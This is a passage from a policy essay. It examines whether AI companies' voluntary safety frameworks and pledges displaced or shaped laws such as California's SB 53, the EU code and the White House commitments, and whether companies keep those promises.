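None of this establishes that the Accord prevented a law, because the administration had ruled out compulsory licensing three months before anyone signed.

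The Accord could still delay a law by giving members of Congress a reason to wait. Mascellino reports that, according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. At least one signatory has already used the Accord to argue for going further. Two months after the Accord, Amodei outlined a federal law and cited the Accord as support for evaluators across the industry. No member of Congress is known to have cited it as a reason to vote against a particular bill. Such a citation would be much stronger evidence that the Accord had stood in for a law.

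### Whether companies keep their pledges

If companies reliably kept their promises, it would matter less that a pledge had displaced a law. The most direct test so far is a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scored all sixteen signatories on their public disclosures.

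OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, partly because publishing the details would help a thief. The 17 percent figure means that two years after the promise, an outsider could not confirm that most companies had kept it. That doesn't show that most leave their models unprotected, but it is nearly as serious when nobody inspects compliance, because officials who rely on the pledge can't confirm it either.

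In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development.

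The scores are low partly because the frameworks were judged by standards from nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to learn to quantify risk. AI companies often can't say how likely a catastrophe is. The lack of thresholds for a pause is harder to excuse, because all the Seoul signatories had promised to define the point at which a risk became intolerable. The low scores also matter for the state laws, because a company with a weak framework can comply fully with those laws and still do little.

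It is too early to assess the Accord, whose first deadlines fall on 31 December. It will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but much harder to judge whether its minimum standards are any good if the company writes them and keeps them internal.

### Why enforcement can make companies promise less

Until 2026, an American developer that violated its own safety framework faced little more than criticism. Now that California can seek a penalty for a violation, a large developer has a reason to promise less in its framework.

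Suppose a strong promise is worth $5 million to a company in goodwill, and the company sees a 20 percent chance that it will have to break it. If breaking it would cost $10 million in lost trust, the expected cost is $2 million and the promise is worth making. A $1 million fine for breaking it, California's maximum for a single violation, would raise the expected cost only to $2.2 million. A fine above $15 million would raise it above $5 million, and the company would do better to leave the promise out.

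By this arithmetic, California's fines alone should hardly affect what large developers promise, though the expense and embarrassment of a lawsuit might. The EU's fines are big enough to matter, but the code limits how far signatories can retreat, because they must still commit to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The danger of retreat would be greatest under a law that imposed heavy fines but left companies completely free to write their own rules.

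The separate compliance documents look like an example of this effect. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its equivalent the following May. Keeping these documents separate would suit a company that wanted to promise more than it could be held legally answerable for.

OpenAI also has a reasonable basis for keeping the two documents separate. The laws define catastrophe differently from its Preparedness Framework and, unlike the framework, depend on how much computing power a developer used for training. A single document would have needed two sets of definitions.

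An early dispute may have made companies more careful about their wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required for a model so capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI published its new document for regulators three months later, though the dates alone don't show that the dispute prompted it. No penalty under SB 53 is known, so companies are still guessing how strictly a court would read their promises.

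### Where the explanation falls short

The loosening began before California's SB 53 became law, which suggests that fear of enforcement did not drive it. Anthropic added its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own in April 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta made parts of their frameworks stricter in April 2026, when the law was already in force.

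It also doesn't explain well why Anthropic dropped the pause. By February 2026 the company had a separate document for the state, and the promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, so removing the promise would have brought little legal relief. Keeping it would have carried some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. But a company breaks that rule by misdescribing what it does, and Anthropic could have avoided the problem by announcing that it was invoking its exception.

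A stronger counterexample is the promise in OpenAI's legal document not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk. The EU code requires this promise but California doesn't, so OpenAI probably wrote it for the EU code and made it enforceable in California by using one document for both. The legal document's sections on accepting and reducing risk also omit the Preparedness Framework's exception for careless rivals. If OpenAI used that exception to lower its safeguards, it would still have to justify the remaining risk under the binding legal document.

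The commitment is weaker on development than on release. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches the Critical threshold before the company has specified safeguards. The corresponding section of the legal document provides only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use".

Disclosure laws may also influence companies by setting an example of what a responsible promise looks like. Anthropic writes that the "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals in its new roadmap borrow from the transparency approach it had championed for legislation. The company had helped persuade legislators that, for now, the law should require developers to publish their plans. It later partly replaced its own promise to stop with published plans.

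Some of what Anthropic offered in exchange was also less of a concession than it seemed. Williams and Freund observe that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53's quarterly reports and the EU code already require. Regulators were due to receive much of it anyway, but the Risk Reports also let the public read it, along with Anthropic's reasons for going ahead.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that without such a law, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law passed, and within five months Anthropic had increased its disclosures and dropped its promise to pause. A disclosure law can protect disclosure from competitive pressure, but it does not reduce the commercial disadvantage of holding back a model.

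Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. This would matter more now than in 2023, because under the state laws a company that weakens its framework also weakens its legal duty. The April revisions at Google DeepMind and Meta don't support this fear. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August but has not yet published will be a better test.

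### How much the record can prove

About a dozen companies have frameworks, and only a handful of governments have tried to regulate those companies. There is also no group of frontier developers without frameworks to compare them with, whereas King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. The frameworks may have delayed stricter laws by a few months everywhere, but the record would not show it.

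The EU adopted a duty to reduce risk, California and New York required disclosure, and Congress passed nothing, though officials in all four places could read the same company frameworks. The frameworks therefore can't explain why the results differ. Politics in each place, including how hard the companies lobbied there, is the likelier explanation.

The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 were both voluntary, carried no penalties and involved many of the same companies. Biden followed his with a binding order three months later. Trump signed his after revoking that order, and in the two months since has added only deadlines that the companies agreed to. The main change between the two was in the government's attitude to regulation. This supports Anthropic's complaint about an anti-regulatory climate more than the charge that its own framework stood in for a law, at least at the federal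 level.

The charge that companies' frameworks stood in for stricter law is harder to dismiss when applied to the content of the laws that passed. When California's and New York's governors wanted something milder than a power to block models, the frameworks were a ready alternative that sounded serious and that most large developers could accept. Without the frameworks, the governors might have accepted a stricter bill or signed nothing. The letters and amendments that companies sent while the governors were deciding would help show which was more likely.
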